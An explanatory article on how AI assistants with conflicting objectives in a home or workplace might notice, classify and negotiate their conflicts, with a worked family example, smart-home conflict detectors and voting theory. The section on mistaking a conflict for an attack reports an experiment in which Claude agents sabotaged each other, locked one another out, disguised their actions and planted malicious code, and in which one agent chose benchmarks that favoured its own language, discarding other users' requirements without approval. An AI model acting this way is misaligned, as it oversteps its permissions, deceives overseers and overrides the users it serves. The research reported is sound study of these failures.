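# How AI assistants with different objectives can negotiate their conflicts in a household or organisation

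## Two assistants, one household: the problem and an example

An AI assistant, often called an agent, is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can take actions along the way, such as booking a dentist appointment, ordering groceries or changing a setting on the home router. A chatbot only answers questions. Two chatbots in one home might give opposite advice about bedtime, but two agents with access to the same calendar can undo each other's bookings.

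Every assistant acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person (a parent, a pupil, an employee) or a group such as a family or a firm. An assistant's objective is what its principal or maker has told or trained it to bring about. Objectives tend to be narrower than what the principal cares about, and this causes much of the trouble between assistants. A father who sets up a tutoring assistant cares about his daughter's marks, but also about her sleep, the mood at dinner and the phone bill. The assistant's instructions probably cover only the marks.

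### Why a home or an office ends up with several

A single assistant for everybody would avoid much of this. In September 2026 Google Labs, which develops experimental products, extended its agent CC to families and households (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*). CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can share information with it (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*). It manages the group's calendars, tasks and reminders, fills out forms and plans meals. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a workplace counterpart, "multiplayer agents", which are models that work with many people at the same time. An agent of this kind is a coordinator if it receives every principal's request and decides for all of them. Simulations in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026)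 support using a coordinator, since groups fared worse when each person had a separate agent.

Households acquire several assistants mostly because companies sell a separate one for each job. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes several. Fambot collects school messages, sports practices and meal plans and sends the family a summary of the next day each evening. Ollie keeps track of calendars, email and homework. Orbits shops, books venues and orders services for the home, and Miso arranges flights, taking into account the traveller's preferences and bonus points. A family that picks a favourite for each job soon has three or four, from companies that never planned for their products to interact. A school might add a tutoring assistant that the parents did not choose.

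Some assistants are also designed to serve one person. Each user's copy of Meta's Muse, for example, runs on a private virtual machine (a self-contained computer simulated in Meta's data centre), according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People have reasons to prefer a private agent. An employee who is looking for another job does not want the office's shared agent to handle the interviews, and a teenager may not want her parents' agent to handle her medical questions. If four family members each have a personal agent, the home has four assistants with four different principals.

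Organisations sometimes divide work among assistants on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, simulated a consultancy and a software team using agents that take on different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Like departments, these roles can conflict even though all the agents work for the same client.

### Conflicts between jobs and conflicts between people

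Those two ways of acquiring assistants lead to two different kinds of clash.

In a conflict between jobs, the assistants serve the same people but have different tasks. Suppose a couple wants a holiday that is both cheap and restful. Their travel assistant books a hotel and their budgeting assistant cancels it, because each pursues only one of the couple's two aims. The couple may not disagree about anything. Somebody could ask them what they want, and their answer would be the standard for judging any agreement between the assistants.

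In a conflict between people, each assistant serves someone different. Paliskara and colleagues simulate a case in which a group books lodging together and each traveller has an agent. The travellers' payments must add up to the listed price, so if one person pays less, someone else pays more. The conflict remains even if every agent follows its own user's instructions perfectly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Making an assistant more faithful to its user therefore does not resolve the conflict, and may well make it a tougher opponent for the other users' assistants.

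Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of such systems by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate have miscoordinated, as when two drivers both want to avoid a collision and swerve to the same side. Agents with different goals that fail to cooperate are in conflict. The couple's two assistants are in conflict by this definition, since one pursues savings and the other comfort. But the remedy, giving both assistants a fuller account of what the couple wants, looks more like one for miscoordination. No such account exists for the group of travellers. Even if each agent knew every traveller's wishes in full, the agents would still have to decide how to divide the bill.

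Real households mix the two. A child and her parents all want her to pass her exams, but she wants to stay up later than they think wise.

### Where people's assistants already meet

Most recent products that put assistants in contact connect the assistants of different people, and most are designed for work. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) name several in the blog post accompanying *Worse Together*. Several people's agents can add dishes to one group cart through a command-line tool from the delivery company DoorDash. Slack Code brings coding agents from different makers, among them Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot, into channels used by a whole team. OpenAI's "dots" give each person an agent that works for them in a space shared with teammates. Paliskara and colleagues observe that each agent in these products acts for its own user, and that it remains unclear how the agents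 should act for the group.

TalkTo, a messaging service for agents, goes further by letting agents message each other directly. In the example on its page *Messaging for agents*, three colleagues share a server, and one colleague's Claude Code passes unfinished work, with notes, to another's Codex. The service also accepts personal assistants such as Muse and Poke. The page's example is a handover between willing colleagues, which is much easier than settling a dispute.

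There are fewer examples from families so far. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, points to Instinct and Town, two makers of personal agents, as signs that one person's agent will soon talk routinely to a boss's or a wife's. He reproduces a post by a user who had told his Instinct agent to ask his sister's for her Netflix code. The post is a joke, but the sister's agent would still have to decide whether she would grant her brother's request. Hylak himself worries about privacy, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to secure such conversations.

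### What counts as negotiation

In a negotiation, parties with different objectives exchange messages to settle on an outcome they all accept, and no party can impose one. The messages may be offers and concessions (bargaining) or reasons and objections (argumentation). AI agents can bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees each had a Claude agent with $100 to spend in an office market for second-hand goods. The agents haggled in ordinary language, with no preset procedure and without consulting their owners, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one exchange, a seller's agent suggested about $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent pointed to the repairs it needed and offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

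Several other arrangements look similar from outside and work quite differently.

A fixed rule settles a conflict without any negotiation between the assistants. For example, the router could switch a child's devices off at half past nine every night. This rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it doesn't adjust for the exam on Monday.

Obeying a referee is also different from negotiating. Axios reports that Muse can propose an action, but a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Sentinel has no competing task and Muse has nothing to offer it, so they have nothing to trade. The worker agents in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* are in a similar position. A coordinating agent assigns the work and collects the results, while the workers take tasks from a shared queue and lose nothing if another worker takes a task instead.

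Other groups of models debate questions of fact. In security work at Anthropic, agents review each other's reports of software flaws, and an arbiter agent decides which reports are valid. A flaw either exists or it doesn't, so an agent loses nothing by changing its view on good evidence. But an assistant that agrees to a shorter study session gives up part of its objective, even if it was right about everything.

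In practice these arrangements overlap. A fixed rule often determines what happens if the negotiation fails, a referee may be available to step in, and many conflicts between objectives also involve a factual dispute. Even a small example can include all three.

### Maya's Thursday evening

Maya is 14 and has an exam on Monday. Her parents have installed two assistants, and both serve the whole family. The education assistant plans Maya's study sessions and runs them on her tablet. The household assistant looks after sleep, meals and the budget. It also controls the router, which by default cuts off Maya's devices at 21:30. It can postpone the cut-off or move dinner. Today is Thursday, and the education assistant has planned a long session for tonight.

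Each assistant scores every option from 0 to 10 based only on how good the outcome is for its own objective (economists call this score utility). The scores here are made up for illustration.

| Option | What happens | Education assistant | Household assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 minutes of study tonight, ending at 22:15 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 45 minutes tonight and 45 on Saturday | 7 | 7 |
| C | 60 minutes tonight, after an earlier dinner | 8 | 5 |
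| D | No study tonight | 1 | 10 |
| No agreement | The router cuts Maya's devices off at 21:30, in mid-session | 2 | 4 |

The last row is the fallback, the outcome if the assistants reach no agreement. The 90-minute session runs from 20:45 to 22:15, so the cut-off comes halfway through. Maya has studied for 45 minutes, but the education assistant gives this outcome only 2 because she loses a half-finished practice paper and nobody has arranged a session for Saturday. The household assistant gives it 4 because Maya is offline on time but goes to bed furious.

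The fallback rules out options A and D. The household assistant gets 2 from A but 4 from the fallback if the talks fail, so it has no reason to accept A. The education assistant gets 1 from D but 2 from the fallback, so it has no reason to accept D. Each assistant's favourite is therefore unacceptable to the other. Both do better under either B or C than under the fallback, so they have something to negotiate about, and both lose out if the talks fail.

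The two assistants still disagree over B and C. The household assistant prefers B because C disturbs dinner for the whole family. The education assistant prefers C, even though B offers 90 minutes of study and C only 60, because Maya often misses Saturday sessions. If she attends a share *q* of Saturdays, B yields 45 + 45*q* minutes on average, which is less than 60 only when *q* is less than one third. Counting minutes alone, then, the education assistant is right to prefer C only if Maya misses more than two thirds of her Saturday sessions. Her attendance record could show whether she does, but not how much a calm family dinner should count against a quarter of an hour of revision, which isn't a question of fact.

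The conflict in this example is between the assistants' jobs, since both assistants act for the same people, Maya and her parents. It would become a conflict between people if the school had supplied the education assistant to act for Maya alone, and only her parents instructed the household assistant. Every number in the table could stay the same, but there would no longer be one set of principals whose considered wish decides the matter.

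Each assistant scores the options by its own objective and on its own scale, so a point of study may not be worth the same as a point of sleep. Moving from B to C raises the education assistant's score by one and lowers the household assistant's by two, but this does not show that B is better by one point overall. Similarly, the two sevens in row B do not show that the assistants, or the people they serve, would be equally content with it.

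## Noticing a conflict and reading it correctly

Maya's assistants can start negotiating only once they know that they disagree. The table of scores shows the disagreement, but nobody draws up such a table in a real home. The education assistant books a session, the router cuts it off at 21:30, and each assistant learns of the other's plan only afterwards, if at all. It then has to work out what kind of conflict this is. Two assistants that have booked the same hour in the calendar need to take turns, but taking turns won't help two assistants that disagree about how much sleep a 14-year-old can lose before an exam.

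### Five kinds of conflict

*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) classifies the conflicts that arise when several AI agents manage the same telecoms network. It is an internet draft, a working document of the body that sets the internet's technical standards, and it contains no experiments. The categories apply fairly well to a home, because a home also has shared equipment and several programs with the authority to change it.

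Janz and colleagues start from actions, so an agent that only observes and reports cannot directly conflict with anything. A sleep tracker that records six hours of sleep for Maya does not conflict with the education assistant, but the household assistant may, once it uses that figure to make the cut-off earlier. Similarly, a disagreement about facts, such as the date of the exam, matters only when it leads the two assistants to incompatible actions.

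Some pairs of demands cannot both be met. In the network example, one instruction keeps the data rate of a mobile cell below 5 megabits per second and another keeps it above 8. At home, one instruction might keep Maya's tablet online until 22:15 while another takes all her devices offline at 21:30. Anyone who reads both instructions can see the conflict. The remedies are crude: refuse one request, send it back to whoever made it, or apply a priority rule.

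Other demands compete without directly contradicting each other. A network operator may ask for a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost, and a family may ask for fresh food every night and a weekly shop under £90. Whether the family can have both depends on this week's prices. Janz and colleagues call this the most common kind of conflict in operation, though they give no counts. It includes competition for something limited, such as a tablet that two children share, and trade-offs between aims, such as study and sleep. Refusing one side outright would be a poor remedy, since the assistants can usually partly meet both demands.

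Clashes of order arise when two agents act on the same thing and the result depends on who acts first. Suppose the education assistant finds 18:00 free and books it for Maya's revision while the household assistant moves dinner to 18:00. If they act a minute apart, the second assistant sees the first one's entry and picks another time, but if they act in the same second, Maya is booked for both. Making the assistants write to the calendar one at a time, with a rule about who goes first, prevents this.

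Side effects are harder to catch because the agents act on different things. In the standard network example, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature undoes the gain. In Maya's home, the household assistant might dim her bedroom lights from 21:00 to help her wind down, and the education assistant might send a timed quiz to her phone at 21:15. The quiz could leave her wide awake at 22:00, though neither instruction mentions the other's device.

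Finally, a plan can conflict with a standing rule that no agent is pursuing as a goal, such as a setting somebody made by hand years ago. If the school locked its tablets at 22:00, Option A, which runs to 22:15, would fail even if both assistants agreed to it, and there would be no agent to bargain with. One solution is to give either the rule or the plan precedence. Janz and colleagues also suggest turning the rule into an objective that some agent looks after. Maya's router already works like this, because the household assistant looks after the cut-off and the education assistant therefore has an agent to bargain with.

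Assistants can easily misclassify a conflict. If Maya's assistants compare only their plans, a session until 22:15 and a cut-off at 21:30, they will conclude that the demands cannot both be met, and one of them will refuse. If they compare the reasons for the plans, enough revision before Monday and enough sleep tonight, they will find that the demands are only in tension, which leaves room for options B and C. Treating a fixed limit as negotiable is the opposite mistake and wastes time, because negotiation cannot extend the session past 22:00 if the tablet locks then.

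### Conflicts in the plans and conflicts in operation

Janz and colleagues think the five kinds often matter less for choosing a remedy than whether a conflict is visible in the plans or appears only when the agents carry them out. Inspecting the plans usually reveals demands that cannot both be met, but it often misses trade-offs and side effects.

In their worked example, four programs together give one service on a live network more capacity. The program controlling the radio reacts within a fraction of a second and takes capacity from a neighbouring service. The program controlling the routes needs seconds or minutes to catch up, and meanwhile another program is letting in users at the higher quota. During that time, the neighbouring service is too slow. Every program did its job correctly, and a reviewer reading the requests one by one would have approved them all.

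Checking plans beforehand is enough to catch conflicts visible in them, provided the assistants share their plans in a form others can check. Sharing also prevents some conflicts, because an assistant told about the early dinner will plan around it. For conflicts that appear only in operation, Janz and colleagues recommend testing the combined plan on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and reviewing the results after the real plan has run. If the review finds harm, the system restores the last settings that worked and alerts a human operator.

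The simulation is the part that transfers worst to a home. A simulated house could show whether the heating will warm Maya's room by seven, but not whether she will turn up on Saturday. Suppose the assistants agree on option B, and the household assistant also arranges family film nights on Fridays. Nothing in the calendar overlaps, but after a month the attendance record shows that Maya sleeps through her Saturday sessions. Only a review would find this, and losing a few sessions before then is tolerable. But if the front door were going to unlock itself, a family would want to know beforehand.

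### A detector for clashing routines

*Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts* (Barricelli and Fogli, 2023) describes a check for Amazon's Alexa that runs whenever someone in a shared home tries to save a new scheduled routine. A scheduled routine is a sequence of actions that smart devices carry out at a set time.

The detector compares each action in the new routine with the actions in existing routines. It looks for two actions that overlap in time and either use the same device or change the same feature of a room, such as sound, light or temperature. The overlap is certain if both actions start at the same moment or if one starts within the other's stated duration. For example, turning on the television at 19:00 clashes with music from 18:50 to 19:30. Most actions have no stated duration, so the detector assumes one, perhaps thirty minutes for music. If the new routine falls within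 that window, the assistant only warns of a possible conflict and lets the user decide, because the other person may want just ten minutes of music.

When the conflict is certain, the system picks a winner. Each user has ranked nine motives, including study, rest, work and entertainment, and gives a motive for every routine. The routine whose motive ranks higher on its owner's list wins. If the motives rank equally, the system compares the owners' age groups, where children have the lowest priority. If that is also a tie, the existing routine stays. A user whose new routine loses can change it and try again. If the existing routine loses, the assistant deletes it and tells its owner.

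Suppose Maya creates a routine that keeps the living-room light on until 22:15 so that she can study, which is first on her list of motives. Her father has a routine that turns the light off at 21:30 so that he can rest, which is second on his. Maya's motive ranks higher, so the assistant deletes her father's routine. If he had put rest first, they would have tied and he would have won because he is older. Barricelli and Fogli added the motives because, under an age hierarchy alone, younger people would lose even when they had the better reason. But the method compares positions on two private lists, which is as doubtful as comparing the two assistants' scores. It also picks a winner when turning the light off at 22:00 might have suited both.

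A family of three and a group of four housemates tried the prototype. All of them completed their tasks and liked the approach. This is an encouraging sign that it is usable, but it gives little evidence about whether it would reduce arguments over months of use.

### SHACR: a map of side effects

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) uses as its main example a flat with three rules: a robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, the system takes movement in the hallway as a sign that somebody is home, and the front door unlocks in the daytime when somebody is home. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they unlock an empty flat when the vacuum sets off the motion sensor on its way through the hall. Comparing the rules' devices and times would not reveal this conflict.

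SHACR checks for three classes of conflict. Logical conflicts are contradictory commands to one device, such as those from a cooling rule and an energy-saving rule that both control the air conditioner. In semantic conflicts, one rule changes the room in a way that triggers another. For example, the heater warms the room, which makes a motorised window open, and the room then cools until the heater comes back on. Physical conflicts involve a longer chain of devices, as with the vacuum. In Janz and colleagues' terms, logical conflicts are demands that cannot both be met, and the other two are side effects.

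Side effects normally appear only once devices are running. SHACR can find some of them earlier because its map of the home already includes them. The map lists rooms, devices and rules, and links events to their physical effects, for instance "vacuum running" to "motion detected in the hall".

1. **Scan.** It retrieves the part of the map that covers one flat, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests) looks for conflicting pairs of rules. For each pair it traces the chain of devices behind the conflict, explains it in plain language and proposes a repair.
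2. **Approval.** The user sees the explanation and the exact change. The language model cannot make the change without the user's consent.
3. **Execution.** The system applies the approved repair. It may change a rule's trigger, conditions, action or priority, but it may not delete rules or devices, or invent new ones.
4. **Verification.** It checks the two rules again. If they still conflict, it proposes another repair, and it stops when it has resolved every conflict or has no permitted repair left.

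For the vacuum, a suitable repair would be a condition that ignores the hallway sensor during cleaning.

Marghalani and colleagues tested conflict detection on 203 rules in 70 simulated flats. They took the rules from public collections for two popular smart-home platforms and adapted them where necessary. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict. The table compares SHACR with IoTC², an older method that looks for contradictory commands in the text of the rules, and with SHACR's language model working without the map. F1 combines the share of real conflicts that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

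| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoTC², rule text only | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Language model, rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Language model, rule text and seven examples | 53 | 19 | 0.66 |
| SHACR, no examples | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| SHACR, three examples of conflicts | 79 | 20 | 0.84 |
| SHACR, seven examples, four of them harmless | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

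Most of the improvement came from the map. Without it, the model missed more than half of the conflicting rules, because nothing in their text connects a vacuum to a lock. Examples helped much more when the model also had the map, probably because it could then check whether two rules that seemed to conflict affected each other.

The 0.95 is optimistic, however, because Marghalani and colleagues chose the four harmless examples to match the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had been raising on these same flats. They doubt that a real home would see no false alarms. For a new home, 0.79 is probably the better guide. At that setting SHACR found 89% of the logical conflicts and 77% of the physical ones, but only 52% of the semantic ones, like the heater and the window. The tests did not measure the quality of the repairs. The verification step checks only for contradictory commands to a shared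 device, so it would not establish that the vacuum can no longer open the door.

Assistants would make the job harder. The simulated flats had about three fixed rules each, whereas Maya's assistants make new plans every day, so somebody would have to rescan the home each time. SHACR also treats a conflict as a fault to repair. That suits the vacuum, but wanting both revision and a calm dinner is not a fault.

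### Mistaking a conflict for an attack

Both detectors can read all the rules before anything happens. Assistants from different companies may not be able to read each other's rules, in which case an assistant can tell only that something keeps undoing its work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on this situation. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them conflicting instructions for a program running on a fourth machine. One copy had to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model they tested.

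All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, by shutting down each other's programs, locking each other out of the machine and disguising what they were doing. A run could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one refused to carry on
- by truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to stop
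- not at all, when they had not settled the matter by the end.

In the test, 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the newest model there from Anthropic's most capable line, ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of fights unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces, ahead of Mythos Preview, so more capable models did not always reach more truces.

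These shares are based only on how the runs ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. It warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force more quickly.

The trouble began when agents misread why their changes kept disappearing. An agent in that position could suppose that somebody is attacking it, or that somebody else has a different instruction. If it supposes an attack, defending its work seems reasonable, but the defence looks like an attack to the other agents, who respond in kind. Soon each agent has good evidence of hostility that did not exist at the start. Agents got out of this loop when they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. In many of those runs, they left written apologies, removed their malicious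 code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted its own bad behaviour and wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity." Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, that of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, expects the same thing outside the laboratory. He says two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. He recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for their tasks and requiring human approval for sensitive actions.

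The conflict was simple. The three demands could not all be met, and anyone who had compared the three instructions would have seen this before any code was written. Instead, the agents had to infer the conflict from the damage it caused.

We don't know how often this would happen in a real home. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents extensive control of the shared machine. They also tested only Claude models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a post on a personal blog, therefore treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a fight develops but not how often fights happen. This seems right, and the same limit applies to the 98%.

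Maya's assistants could easily make this mistake, though. Suppose the household assistant finds that tonight's cut-off has moved to 22:15. The cause could be a fault, Maya tampering with the router, or the education assistant following its instructions. If the household assistant assumes tampering, it will restore the original cut-off and lock the setting, which will also disconnect the education assistant, because that runs on Maya's tablet. A note beside the new setting with the name of the assistant that changed it, the reason and the end time would remove most of the doubt, although Maya could forge the note unless the router checks who wrote it.

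### Whether a truce helps the users

A truce ends the sabotage, but it doesn't by itself deliver the finished program the users asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which each would produce its own version and the fastest would win. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects that no user had approved this agreement, which discarded the requirements of two of the three users.

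The program could move to only one language, so two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, but the contest between the agents also kept the users from choosing which language. A truce that hands the question to a person avoids this problem. According to the LessWrong commentary, stopping to ask for human help is the whole point of the experiment. On that view, an unfinished task is the right result, because no agent could know which of the three instructions the users would want to keep.

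Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "truce". Anthropic counts any ending that all the agents accept, whether they stop and call a person or choose a winner themselves. Anthropic reports that the agents asked for a human in many of the successful runs and held contests in several, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often they left the decision to the users.

Even a truce that both assistants keep can be a poor outcome in Maya's home. If they only promise not to touch each other's settings, Maya gets the fallback, which both assistants score well below option B. If they ask her mother at dinner, she can choose B in a few seconds. If they ask at 21:25, or while she is on a plane, asking achieves no more than the truce.

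An assistant also shouldn't give way at the first sign of resistance. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that developers want agents to stick to their assigned task when other agents try to divert them, but that an overeager agent may take extreme measures and turn a small mistake into a conflict. An education assistant that cancelled revision whenever the household assistant objected would avoid conflict but wouldn't help Maya.

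*The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that the rule for stopping and calling a person should be outside the agents' control, because some of them fought first and apologised later. In Maya's home, the router could enforce such a rule. If two assistants reversed the same setting twice in one evening, the router would freeze the setting and send both parents the two instructions side by side. The router would not need to judge who is hostile, and the rule would work even if both assistants had misread the situation.

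## Shared priorities: what the assistants appeal to

Maya's mother could settle tonight's clash from her phone, but she probably doesn't want to answer the same question every evening. She can instead write down the household's shared priorities once, where both assistants can read them, setting out what matters more when the assistants' aims clash. These priorities save her trouble only if the assistants can apply them without her help, so their form matters as well as their content.

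### Limits, rankings and weights

A hard limit is a condition that no agreement may break, whatever one assistant offers the other in return. Suppose the parents make the 21:30 cut-off a hard limit instead of a default. Option A runs past 21:30, so it is ruled out. Options B, C and D all stay within the limit, so it can't help the assistants choose among them.

Limits suit conditions that the family would not give up under any circumstances and that a device can check. The router can check a time, but a limit of "enough sleep" would leave the assistants arguing about how much is enough. A limit also applies without exception, so if a power cut delayed Maya's session, the router would still disconnect her ten minutes before the end of a practice paper.

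A strict ranking puts the aims in order and uses a lower aim only to break ties on the aims above it. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Exact ties are rare, so the lower aim hardly ever counts. If the parents keep the limit and rank learning first, the assistants compare only the education scores, which are 8 for C, 7 for B and 1 for D, so C wins. C scores one point more than B for learning but two points less for the household, and it would still win however low its household score was. If the parents rank the household's aims first, D wins and Maya does no revision tonight.

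Weights state how much each aim counts. The assistants multiply each score by its weight and add the results. With equal weights and the limit in place, B gets 14, C gets 13 and D gets 11. To see how much depends on the weights, let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to learning, with 1 − *w* for the household's aims:

- B scores 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7, whatever *w* is.
- C scores 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*.
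- D scores 1*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 9*w*.

D is best when *w* is below one third, B when it is between one third and two thirds, and C when it is above two thirds. C is therefore best only if learning counts more than twice as much as the household's aims.

| Shared priorities | Option chosen |
|---|---|
| Learning first, no limit | A |
| 21:30 limit, then learning first | C |
| 21:30 limit, then household aims first | D |
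| 21:30 limit, then equal weights | B |
| 21:30 limit, then learning counts three times as much | C |

Under a weighted sum, a compromise can lose at every weight when more extreme options are available. Without the limit, A scores 2 + 8*w*, which overtakes B once *w* passes five eighths. C then never wins at any weight, although a family could reasonably prefer it to both A and B.

Weights also need more information than the other two forms. A limit on time needs no scores, and a strict ranking needs only each assistant's own order of the options. Adding scores makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. If the education assistant's maker had used a scale from 0 to 20, B and C would tie at 21 under equal weights, though nothing about the evening would have changed. The parents can avoid this problem by considering which exchanges they would accept. If they would accept the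 disturbed dinner for the extra learning in C, they are giving learning more than two thirds of the weight on these scales. Even then, an assistant could get the option it prefers more often by exaggerating its scores.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put all three forms into one formula for an assistant that serves several people. The assistant chooses the action *a* that maximises

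*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), with *a* in *F*.

*U*₁ is the first person's score for the action and *w*₁ is that person's weight. *F* is the set of permitted actions, and hard limits remove actions from it. A strict ranking can also remove actions, through a rule that no action may satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request. These weights apply to people, whereas Maya's parents were weighting jobs.

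Whichever form the parents choose, shared priorities can impose an outcome that an assistant would have refused in a negotiation. The education assistant would refuse D because D leaves it worse off than the fallback, but it has to accept D if the parents have already ranked the household's aims.

### Thresholds as a repair

Parents who rank learning first probably don't mean that one more point of learning justifies any amount of disruption. They can express this with a threshold. If they put learning first only among options that score at least 6 for the household, B and D remain, and B wins on learning. They could also treat all education scores of 7 or more as equally good. B and C then tie on learning, and B wins because it scores higher for the household.

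The result now depends on the exact threshold. If the parents lower the household's minimum from 6 to 5, C becomes eligible again and wins. A tiny difference near the threshold can change the outcome, even though a large difference well above it may have no effect. This is tolerable when the threshold reflects something real, such as the hour after which Maya is too tired for school, but harder to defend when somebody just picked a round number.

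Another repair is to treat near-ties as ties, and this one can go wrong. Suppose the assistants ignore any difference of one point in learning and let the household's aims decide instead. They are comparing three sessions:

| Session | Education score | Household score |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 3 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 |
| Short | 6 | 7 |

Medium beats long, because they nearly tie on learning and the household prefers medium. Short beats medium for the same reason. But long beats short, because two points of learning is too large a difference to ignore. Assistants that compared the sessions in pairs would therefore find that each one loses to another. They can avoid this by comparing every session with the best education score available, which is 8. Long and medium are within one point of it and short is not, so the assistants choose between long and medium based on the household's aims,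 which favour medium.

### Who sets the priorities

Both of Maya's assistants serve the whole family, so her parents would probably write the priorities, but the school sets the exam and Maya has to revise for it. Ranking the people, with parents above school and school above Maya, would be easy, but Yang and colleagues think seniority alone could entrench existing inequalities of power. They use a ranking of this kind to test assistants and warn against reading it as a recommendation. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on things like ownership, delegation and consent, and they want users to be able to contest an assistant's decision.

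In a home, such a policy could divide authority by subject. The parents own the router and are responsible for Maya's health, so they decide when her devices are turned off. The school decides what the exam covers. Maya could decide how to use her Saturdays, since no plan for Saturday works unless she takes part.

Some choices fall under several subjects, however. B affects tonight's revision, the family's dinner and Maya's Saturday. Suppose the family and the school vote on the three options that the limit leaves open:

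| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | C | B | D |
| Parents | B | D | C |
| Maya | D | C | B |

The school wants as much revision as possible and doesn't trust the Saturday session. The parents want a calm dinner above all. Maya wants the evening off, but if she must revise, she would rather finish tonight than lose her Saturday morning. The school and Maya prefer C to B, the school and the parents prefer B to D, and the parents and Maya prefer D to C. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the assistants can't settle the conflict by majority vote.

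### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem altogether. His theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The group's ranking must cover all the options and be consistent, so that if it places B above D and D above C, it also places B above C. There must be at least two people and at least three options. Arrow set four conditions:

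- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings the people have.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers B to C, the group's ranking places B above C.
- **Independence.** The group's order of B and C depends only on how each person orders B and C. Opinions about D make no difference to it.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

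No rule satisfies all four conditions. Under independence, a rule must settle each pair of options separately, as a majority vote does, and the separate results can form a circle like the one in Maya's family. A rule that also respects unanimity can exclude circles in every case only by copying one person's ranking.

Families can still settle many disagreements. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many real disagreements don't involve the rankings that cause trouble. If the only question were Maya's bedtime, and each person liked a time less the further it was from their favourite, a majority vote would work. With favourites of 21:30, 22:00 and 23:00, the middle time, 22:00, would beat any other. A family may also be happy to break one of the conditions. Parents who always get their way on a 14-year-old's bedtime are a "dictator" in Arrow's sense,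 and many people would think that proper.

The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The parents may know that Maya would mind losing her Saturday only a little, while a spoilt dinner would upset them a lot. Suppose everyone rates the options from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for each of them:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Parents | 9 | 2 | 5 |
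| Maya | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 11 |

These ratings match the rankings that produced the circle, but B now wins clearly. Adding ratings works for any ratings, respects unanimity, compares B with C regardless of D, and makes nobody a dictator. Arrow's theorem does not forbid it, because ratings contain more information than rankings.

All of this depends on a point meaning the same for everyone. Amartya Sen, also an economist, showed in 1970 that the theorem still applies to numerical scores if they cannot be compared between people. If Maya's 6 might equally well be a 3 or a 12 on her father's scale, the totals are meaningless. Family members make rough comparisons all the time ("it matters much more to her than to us"), based on years of living together. An assistant that has only the numbers people typed in has much less information for making them.

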